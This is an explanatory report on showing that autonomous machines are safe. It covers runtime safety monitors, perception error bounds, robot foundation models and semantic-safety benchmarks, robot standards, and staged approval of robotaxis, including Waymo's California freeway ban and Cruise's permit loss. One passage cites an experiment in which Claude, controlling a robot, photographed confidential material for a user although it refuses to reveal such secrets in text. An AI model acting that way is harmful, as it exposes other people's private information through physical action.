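d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)²/2b − v_f²/2B

The rear car drives at v_r and takes time t to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. The front car drives at v_f and brakes at no more than B. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least about 40 metres.

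The required gap depends heavily on what the designer assumes about the other driver. If the car in front never braked harder than 6 metres per second squared, 32 metres would be enough. Larger gaps are safer in an emergency, but on a busy road other cars keep moving into them. IEEE standard 2846, from 2022, lists the assumptions such models should make about other road users but does not set their values.

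If every road user followed the rules and their sensors were right, there would provably be no collisions. But a car that follows the rules can still be hit by others, and a rule about keeping a gap to the car ahead does little to prevent a crash from behind.

### The monitor has to perceive the hazard

Auto GCAS uses a stored terrain map, but no map can show in advance where pedestrians will be. A driverless car's monitor therefore needs cameras or other sensors and, usually, a learned component to interpret their data. If the main controller misses a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same network, the monitor will miss the pedestrian too and won't intervene to prevent a collision.

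Fenn and colleagues examine several solutions. The monitor could have its own sensors and check for conditions, such as low light, in which the main network is known to perform badly. Critics reply that the main system will surely have better perception than its monitor. The monitor could instead look for out-of-distribution inputs, but many detectors for those are neural networks themselves. If the monitor or the switch also has to be learned, verifying it may be as hard as verifying the main controller, which would remove the advantage of a simple safety layer.

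Researchers have made more progress on sensors that detect an obstacle but misjudge where it is. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Sarah Dean, Andrew Taylor and colleagues (2020) require the barrier condition to hold for every position consistent with the measurement, given a known limit on the error. Suppose the car's camera puts the wall 30 metres away but could be wrong by up to 5 metres. The monitor must then use 25 metres as the distance, so the car must brake gently, at 1.25 metres per second squared, when it could otherwise have held its speed. Dean and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway.

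Shuo Yang, George Pappas and colleagues (2023) estimated the limit on the error from data in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, and applied their method to a one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner. In conformal prediction, a developer measures the network's errors on examples with known answers and finds a value that, say, 99% of those errors stay below. That value then serves as the limit for new inputs.

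This is an advance because it works for any network and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. But at 20 images a second, errors would exceed a 99% limit for each image once every five seconds on average. The new inputs must also come from the same conditions as the examples, so a limit measured in sunshine may not hold in fog. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees lapse outside the operational design domain, and that it is hard to detect when a machine has left it. The method also can't help if the network fails to detect the wall, because there is then no distance estimate to correct.

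### The model has to be right

The car's margin h depends on the braking strength b. If the road is wet and the real value of b is 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 5, a switching monitor will still let the car drive at 10 metres per second until the wall is 10 metres away, which is the correct stopping distance for a dry road. The car will then brake as hard as it can and hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

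Damage can have the same effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may not work correctly after a physical failure, because the failure can change how the machine responds to commands and the backup was designed for an undamaged machine. Designers can allow for a range of conditions, such as by always assuming the weakest brakes they consider plausible. But if they always assume icy roads, the car will drive very slowly on dry ones, and if they assume less severe conditions, the guarantee covers only the conditions they chose.

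### Machines that can't simply stop

The backup also needs a safe state to bring the machine to. For a slow cart on an empty floor, stopping is enough. A rocket's flight termination system destroys the rocket, which is acceptable when nobody is on board or below. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so designers often have the backup fly it in a circle through clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar solution for spacecraft, which can enter orbits that keep them apart. But an aeroplane can circle safely only while its fuel lasts and the airspace stays clear, so someone still has to plan a landing.

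A walking robot has less time. In the simplest model of walking, the body is a weight on top of a stiff leg, like an upside-down pendulum. If the weight is 1 metre high and passes over the foot at 0.8 metres per second, the robot can come to rest only if it places its next foot about 26 centimetres ahead. If the foot lands 0.3 seconds later, it has to land about 65 centimetres ahead. The robot must therefore take another step to stop, and if a child has just crawled into that spot, the robot can only step on the child or fall.

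The monitor can reduce this danger by approving a step only if the robot already has a checked plan for coming to rest after it. If the software later fails to find a new plan, the robot completes the old one. Hobbs and colleagues explain that even the program that proposes these plans can be unverified, because the monitor checks each plan before the robot depends on it. But the check assumes that the spot where the robot plans to step will still be clear when its foot comes down, which a robot can rely on in a fenced area but not in a family kitchen.

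### Hazards that aren't distances

All of these monitors check quantities such as position, speed and force. Suppose someone asks a household robot for a glass of water, and it picks up a cup of bleach from beside the sink. The arm moves slowly, keeps the required distance and stops gently before the person's hand. A separation monitor would not flag these movements.

A designer could add the rule that the robot must never hand anyone a cup of bleach. The rule is easy to write but hard to apply, because bleach looks much like water to a camera. To identify the liquid, the monitor would need a chemical sensor, a record of where the liquid came from, or a learned component with enough general knowledge to flag an unlabelled cup beside a sink as possibly unsafe. The learned component would again put an unverified network inside the safety layer.

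Sometimes a designer can guard against such a hazard with a limit on position. If the household keeps its chemicals in one cupboard, the monitor can stop the gripper from reaching inside, and engineers can verify that rule as thoroughly as any other position limit. The rule protects people only while the chemicals stay in the cupboard.

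## Can general-purpose robots be shown to be safe?

Designers can write rules only for hazards they have thought of, such as a cupboard of chemicals. A general-purpose household robot may receive an instruction that nobody at the company anticipated, in a kitchen that nobody there has seen. Several companies are building such robots around a robot foundation model, a large model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 humanoid robots shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026.

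### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists three inputs for one such model: text, camera images and measurements from the robot's own body. The output is a set of numbers that describe the robot's next actions. If someone says "put the towel on the hook", the process runs roughly like this:

1. The cameras photograph the kitchen, and sensors measure the angle of each joint.
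2. The network combines these with the instruction and calculates a short stretch of movement, such as 2 centimetres forward, a slight turn of the wrist and a closed gripper.
3. A conventional controller turns those numbers into motor commands.
4. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats until the towel is on the hook.

The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a popular way to train such a model. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text, and make its least-used tokens (the units in which it reads and writes) stand for movements. People then steer a robot through various tasks by remote control, and the developers train the model to output the tokens for those movements. If 256 tokens covered hand movements of up to 5 centimetres either way, each would stand for a step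 of about 0.4 millimetres. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, learned from 970,000 recorded robot episodes, according to Zhu and Cai's *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

Google DeepMind divides longer chores between two models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains that a reasoning model observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, while an action model carries out each step. A chore can therefore go wrong if the reasoning model chooses a bad step, such as laying a towel on the hob, or if the action model carries out a good step badly.

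This arrangement removes the usual starting point of safety assurance, which is a fixed task in a known place. The hospital robot's developer could define the corridor and then look for hazards in it. AMLAS, the method for learned components, also takes its requirements from a defined system. For a home robot, even a crude list of tasks is too long to test. A household with 200 movable objects, ten things to do with each and 30 places to do them would give 60,000 simple instructions. Showing that each instruction fails less than once in 100 attempts would take 300 trials of it without a failure, by the rule of three. One robot would need 34 years to run all the trials at a minute each, and the list still leaves out people, pets and lighting.

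Developers therefore have to argue that results on tested tasks carry over to untested ones. Foundation models are useful because they can generalise to new tasks, but this ability is still unreliable. Google DeepMind lists limited generalisation to tasks unlike the training data as a known limitation of the on-device model.

### What a success rate leaves out

A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right makes 100 mistakes a day. If a chore takes 50 movements and any mistake spoils it, the same robot finishes only 61% of its chores.

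Published success rates are in that region. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives these results for the action model released in July 2026:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
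| Apollo 2 humanoid, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two Franka arms with simple grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

If picking up an object from a table takes 50 movements, a robot that completes 68.4% of such tasks succeeds at about 99.2% of its movements. To complete 99% of the tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.98% of its movements.

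None of these figures measures how dangerous the failures are. The Physical AI Safety Institute points out that a failure can mean freezing, destroying a fragile object or colliding with a person. Suppose one robot fails in 26% of its attempts but only ever freezes, while another fails in 10% and drops something heavy in one failure out of 50. The second robot succeeds more often, but it drops something heavy once in 500 attempts. An approver needs the failures sorted by severity and a record of any harm done during attempts that count as successes, such as the robot hitting someone with its elbow while tying the bag.

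A robot also has to recognise when to stop. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from 57.4% of the time. It found key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres of boiling water, which may overflow the cup.

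The Physical AI Safety Institute expects developers to fix the frequent failures, because nobody will buy a robot that fails this often. It is more worried about robots that do very well in tests but then cause unexpected harm in use. Accident records would help identify such cases, but for humanoids they are hard to interpret. In November 2025, for example, a former safety engineer sued the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleging among other things that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his allegations. Even when an incident is confirmed, calculating an accident rate requires knowing how many hours the robots worked, just as Cruise's crash count meant little without its mileage.

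### Gentle movements can still be dangerous

Contact safety concerns how hard and how fast a robot can hit someone, and whether it can fall on them. Engineers can measure these things and set limits, as they do with separation distances for robot arms, but the limits have to cover the robot's whole body. If the moving part of an arm weighs 5 kilograms, it carries 2.5 joules of energy at 1 metre per second and a sixteenth as much at a quarter of that speed. But if a 30-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, it releases about 206 joules, however slowly its arms were moving.

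Semantic safety concerns whether an action is safe in its surroundings, as with the cup of bleach in the previous section or a towel on a hot hob. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it as covering the "innumerable" common-sense constraints of places where people live, and assigns collision avoidance to separate low-level systems.

A foundation model can also contribute to contact safety. Hansen and Xu report that their reasoning model stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also prohibit safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably lead to injury. A home robot that handles knives and hot pans seems to fall under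 this prohibition, so a developer can't cite the model as the safeguard against such injuries.

### Testing whether a model recognises danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are the best-known tests of semantic safety. The first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), measures how closely a model's answers match people's judgements about whether an instruction is desirable in a given scene. The researchers also tested whether a written "constitution", such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, improved the answers.

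*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based on injury reports from American emergency departments and on the physical limits of robots. In one scenario, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case. The model must name the most likely injury, judge its severity and predict what would happen if the robot told the grandmother. The paper reports results for the leading models of September 2025.

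| What the model had to do | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge the severity after the action | The same scenarios | 66% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | 287 generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average |
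| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow it to handle | 164 images | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models did best at naming a danger in a written description. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. An error of 0.75 seconds is also long for a household accident, since a cup knocked off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. The smaller models that could run on a robot without a network connection generally scored lower than the large ones. Training on examples of physical limits improved the results. Longer reasoning did too, but a robot may not have time for it.

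All the models in the table now have stronger successors, so the percentages are out of date. The test is still easier than working in a real home, for two reasons. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which their human raters disagreed, but a home robot will meet ambiguous cases. The questions also reveal that something may be dangerous. A robot told to "clear the worktop" gets no such hint and has to notice the hot hob while working out how to hold a plate.

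Newer tests come closer to this situation. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026, puts the reasoning model in charge of an action model. It tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe steps, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,092 tasks that test immediate decisions and 540 that test longer sequences. RoboRisk, described in the first section, goes further by measuring the harm that models actually cause.

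Models can also be inconsistent on questions they usually answer correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that are easy for most people. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and a robot would have to make a similar judgement before clearing away cold drinks. The questions form 136 families of four similar variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which counts a family only if the model answers all four variants correctly four times each.

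If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Testers can look for these weak spots, but a robot that checks itself by asking the same question again will often get the same wrong answer.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on visual tasks that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Neither result measures how often robots would cause accidents. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and individual people answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly. But a robot that misidentifies which mug is steaming can burn someone, even if it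 knows everything about burns.

### What the standards cover

No single robot standard covers a general-purpose humanoid everywhere it might work. The main standards divide robots by where they work and by whether they have to balance. The table shows the status of these standards as of mid-2026.

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | The risks of moving around, and non-industrial places | Published in 2025 |
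| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition in force, final draft of its replacement awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Homes and other non-industrial places | Committee draft |

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* says that the new edition of ISO 13482 will consider physical contact between people and robots and give more information on functional safety. The draft standard for balancing robots defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. For household use, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. A humanoid that stacks supermarket shelves could therefore move from the scope of one standard to that of another by walking from the stockroom onto the shop floor.

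Safety assurance is developing more slowly than the robots themselves. *Robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) summarises a guide that examined five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots and found that ISO had not yet published any of them. The article appeared in September, four months before the EU's new Machinery Regulation takes effect. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on standards or cybersecurity.

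China is producing its own standards. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the government recently approved six, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings. A draft government plan calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects including testing and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

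A robot could meet every limit on force, speed and stability and still do something dangerous, such as putting a towel on the hob, so an approver also needs semantic tests. But those tests assess a model rather than an installed robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls the ASIMOV-Agentic tests necessary but insufficient because they don't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

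### Building up evidence for one chore

Zhu and Cai propose collecting physical evidence in stages, and their sequence can be applied to a household chore. Suppose a wheeled robot with two arms has to clear a kitchen worktop next to a ceramic hob, putting dishes in the sink and hanging towels on a hook. (A walking robot would also need evidence about falls.) The developer plans to put one robot in each of 1,000 homes to clear the worktop twice a day, or 730,000 times a year across all homes. All the numbers in this plan are invented.

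1. Recorded data. The developer runs the model on several thousand recordings of kitchens without connecting it to a robot, and specialists check each plan it produces. The recordings include glare, steam, clutter and towels that look like oven gloves. The specialists notice that a hob that is off but still hot can look much like a cold one, so the model can't rely on its cameras to tell them apart. The developer adds a separate controller that prevents the gripper from releasing anything above the hob.

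2. Inert trials. The robot works with a cold hob, blunt knives and plastic cups of cold water. Ceiling cameras record where each object ends up, so the developer doesn't have to trust the robot's own account. In 3,000 clearings, which take 500 hours at ten minutes each, the model never tries to put a towel on the hob. The developer also stages 3,000 attempts to do so, and the separate controller blocks them all.

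3. Expert supervision. The robot moves to real kitchens with hot hobs and real crockery. A trained operator stands beside it with a stop button, and it moves slowly enough for the operator to react. The developer decides beforehand which events will end the trial, such as any contact with a person, and counts every intervention as a failure of the robot.

4. Injected faults. The developer smears a camera lens, shifts the arm's calibration by 2 centimetres, makes two sensors disagree and cuts the power while the robot is holding a glass. Each time, the robot has to reach a safe state. Opening the gripper is not a safe state for a robot that is holding a full pan.

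5. Longer unattended running. The operator waits in the next room for ten minutes, then for an hour, and later leaves the robot alone for whole days. The developer extends the time or adds a new type of kitchen, but not both at once, so that the cause of any new failure is easier to find.

The second stage shows why the safeguard matters. By the rule of three, the trials indicate that the model tries to put a towel on the hob in fewer than 1 in 1,000 clearings, and that the controller fails to stop fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those attempts. If these failures are independent, a towel ends up on the hob less than once in a million clearings, or less than once a year across all the homes. Showing this by testing the whole robot would take about 2.2 million clearings. But the calculation doesn't hold if the model and the controller get the hob's position from the same camera, because one error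 could then cause both to fail.

Zhu and Cai put fault injection after expert supervision. For this chore, testing some of the faults during the inert trials would be safer, because a robot with a smeared lens does less damage with cold water than with hot.

Next, suppose the owner asks the robot to heat some soup. The evidence about its arms and its detection of people still helps, but the rule about the hob must be replaced, because the robot now has to put a pan there. The new rule would have to allow pans and forbid towels, so safety would depend on the controller telling them apart correctly, rather than on the simple position limit that kept the first chore safe.

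### Will existing safety engineering stretch this far?

Hawkins and McDermid expect that general-purpose robots can be shown to be safe if developers build a single safety case with the BIG framework described earlier. Google DeepMind also relies largely on established engineering in its advice for its on-device model. It recommends a reasoning model for semantic safety, conventional controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms built for the particular hardware.

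The Physical AI Safety Institute thinks much more is missing. It mainly argues that research on robot safety has almost always dealt with narrow tasks for which someone could define safety clearly, for example as not hitting a person who enters a factory robot's workspace. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, makes a similar point about frameworks designed for predictable systems in controlled surroundings.

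Safeguards developed for chatbots may not be enough to make general-purpose robots safe. The institute cites an experiment in which Claude controlled a robot and photographed confidential material for a user, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. Robot foundation models also differ from chatbots in their training and often in their structure, so methods for inspecting or restricting one may not work on the other. People could also misuse these robots deliberately, so a safety case has to cover misuse as well as accidents.

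The institute has an interest in this conclusion because it raises money for research on the problem. Its paper also gives examples of older methods that are starting to transfer, including control theory, which researchers have extended from hand-chosen variables to a neural network's internal representations. So the disagreement is partly about how much new work it will take to transfer the older methods.

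The optimists seem to be right about a robot that does only a list of approved chores and refuses everything else. Its developer can identify the hazards of each chore, add safeguards and run trials. This is slow and expensive, but it needs no new kind of safety argument. The institute is right about a robot that accepts any instruction, because its developer would have to show that it recognises hazards nobody has listed, and the semantic tests don't yet support that claim.

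To support a claim that a general-purpose robot is safe, a developer could first predict how often it will do something dangerous in chores it has never been tested on. Someone outside the company would then choose 50 such chores and several unfamiliar homes, and test the robot there with inert materials. If the predictions held across many rounds, an approver would have some reason to trust the robot with chores outside the trials.

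## Who gives permission, in what steps, and when is it withdrawn?

A government, an independent testing body or the manufacturer itself may approve a machine, depending on the machine and the country. Some laws require a company to show that its machine is safe before anyone uses it, while others let the company deploy it first and leave the government to find any defects later.

| Regime | Who has to show what | When | Position in late 2026 |
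|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | The manufacturer shows an authority that the design meets safety requirements | Before carrying passengers | Long established |
| Cars in the EU | The manufacturer shows a national authority that the model meets EU rules | Before sale | Rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022 |
| Cars in the US | The manufacturer declares that the car meets federal standards, and the regulator looks for defects | Mostly after sale | No federal standard for driving software |
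| Robotaxis in California | The company shows the state that it is ready for the next step | Before each step | New rules since April 2026 |
| Self-driving vehicles in Britain | The company shows the government that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Before use | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Machinery in the EU, including robots | The manufacturer declares that it meets the rules, and an outside body checks some learned safety functions | Before sale | New regulation applies from 20 January 2027 |

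### Proof before use or after it

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the European Union until a national authority has approved it. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles limit each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. An approval is valid in every member state, but each country decides where the vehicles may operate. Germany, for instance, requires a separate approval for the operating area.

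Many of the technical rules behind these approvals come from the United Nations. Its first regulation on automated driving, from 2020, covered only lane keeping in slow motorway traffic, and a later version allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft for automated driving systems in general, based on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and reports on systems in service. The draft has two versions, one for countries that approve cars before sale and one for countries where manufacturers certify their own. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled its vote for June 2026. A UN regulation takes at least six months to come into force after a vote, so no company could hold an approval under this one as of early December 2026.

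American manufacturers certify their own cars. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. This lets companies start quickly, but the hazard is already on the road by the time NHTSA acts. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). A state permit can limit operating hours from the start. Legislation on automated vehicles has stalled in Congress, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*.

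Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must first satisfy the government that its vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and it then stays responsible for how the vehicle drives. A service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The government does not expect the full system to be in place until the second half of 2027, but it planned to issue permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

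The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Most manufacturers will still assess their own machines, but an independent body must check machinery that uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" for a safety function. If Agility sold Digit 5 in Europe, the robot might need such a check because it uses machine learning to detect people. The wording is open to dispute, because a network that stays fixed after training arguably doesn't evolve.

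### Permission in steps

California has the most developed system of staged permission. A company must test with a safety driver and then without a driver before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles such as trucks. The company must also prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. The DMV decides on the application.

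The mileage requirement provides little evidence of safety by itself. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rule out only rates above one in about 16,700 miles. Human drivers have one every 265,000 miles by Waymo's benchmark, so a car that has injury crashes 15 times as often as they do could plausibly pass. In the first phase, the safety driver also prevents some of the crashes. The requirement can screen out systems that are clearly not ready, but the safety case has to supply most of the evidence.

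Paid rides need separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, but CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the company still needed the commission's approval for San Diego.

The evidence for each step should deal with the risk that the step adds. One possible sequence for a robotaxi is:

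| Step | What should open it | What should close it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | Simulation and track results, and operators who catch staged errors | Operators miss errors, or a dangerous error returns after a repair |
| Supervised service in a limited area | Few interventions, and a list of the area's hazards that an outsider has reviewed | The cars meet hazards that the list left out |
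| No operator in the same area | Simulations of what the car would have done without each intervention, and a tested plan for dealing with police and fire crews | An injury the car probably caused, a repeated violation or a blocked ambulance |
| A wider area or a new type of road | Tests of the hazards that are new there, such as lane closures on freeways | One of those hazards causes repeated errors, in which case only the new area or road type closes |

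The company and the regulator should agree on the conditions for ending a step before it begins. Once it has begun, a company with paying customers has a reason to treat each event as an exception. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo called its freeway errors in November "largely isolated incidents".

Regulators also need a response milder than a complete shutdown, or they will hesitate to act. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that under the 2018 rules the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and that it acted against just two companies. The DMV can now reduce the size of a fleet, prohibit driving on certain roads, in certain weather or at certain hours, or require a person in the vehicle. To have a restriction lifted, the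 company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo had tested on freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins its chronology with six events in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures.

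On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and by 29 June every driverless car had new software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car down in them.

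According to the recall report, Waymo's cars first returned to freeways on 25 June. They had not yet returned to Bay Area freeways by 30 July, when Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected them back "in the coming days".

The problem soon returned. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo had three more closed-lane incidents on 9 November.

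On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where construction workers were present (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The order, which became public on 17 November, covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply. It is back at the first step on freeways, where it still tests the cars with specialists behind the wheel.

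Waymo filed two federal recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerns police directing traffic by hand. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished that repair on 6 November. The other recall, for closed freeway lanes, still had no permanent remedy on 30 November, and the cars are staying off freeways for now. This spring, Waymo similarly tightened weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a repair for flooded roads. NHTSA accepted the flooding recall report but required an amended one describing the remedy.

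Waymo deserves credit for catching the problem early and restricting its own cars twice. But it also decided when they could return, and both times the cars entered closed lanes again. Given that record, California reasonably took over the decision. Waymo must now show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for its decision or published a numerical target.

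Setting a useful target would require knowing how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly, which Waymo has not published. If they passed 500 a day, eleven errors in the 40 days to 9 November would be about one in 1,800. To show that new software does better, Waymo would need about 5,500 closures without an error, by the rule of three. If its supervised test cars met 50 different closures a night, that would take nearly four months. Simulated and staged closures could shorten this. Several cars passing the same row of cones should count as little more than one trial, because they all run the same software.

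### What Cruise lost by withholding information

In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run paid robotaxis in San Francisco at all hours. Within days, its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to shut Cruise down, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as an impact from the side and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over usually brings a car to a safe state, but here it injured her further.

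The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, and Cruise never regained them. The DMV's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, that a poor internet connection may have kept the regulators from seeing it, and that nobody had described the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal penalty.

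An earlier California case ended differently. In October 2021 a driverless test car from Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign after a rounding error made its software shut down. The state withdrew the company's driverless permit. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, NHTSA accepted the repair, and by late 2022 the state had allowed the company to resume testing with safety drivers. Nobody was hurt in that crash, so the two cases are not fully comparable. But a regulator gets nearly all its evidence from the company, and once it finds that the company has hidden one fact, it has reason to doubt the rest. Britain's Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or to give false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

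### What regulators don't get to see

American companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report the miles their cars drive or whether a person was driving. Companies reported 927 crashes in a year, according to the Assembly's paper, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

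The institute wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its mileage. Researchers also want crash reports to record airbag deployments and use standard injury scales, so they can compare the reports with other federal crash data. Waymo, which already publishes its mileage, supports the recommendations.

California's new rules fill some of the gaps. Companies with a deployment permit previously had to report crashes to NHTSA but not to the DMV. They must now report to the DMV their crashes, total miles, system failures and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking on faster roads. These reports replace the old count of "disengagements", the times when a test driver took over or the system switched itself off.

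The DMV used to learn about stranded cars from social media and the news. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's request.

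Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which could reveal dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. This power dates from July 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. But the notice carries no set penalty, and the company itself forwards it to the DMV. The Assembly's paper notes that the officer has no clear way to check that the DMV received it.

### Delay and consent

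Strict approval requirements can lead to more deaths if they hold back machines that drive better than people. The neurosurgeon quoted by Schneier wants driverless cars to expand quickly for this reason, and Waymo's crash record on city streets supports the argument.

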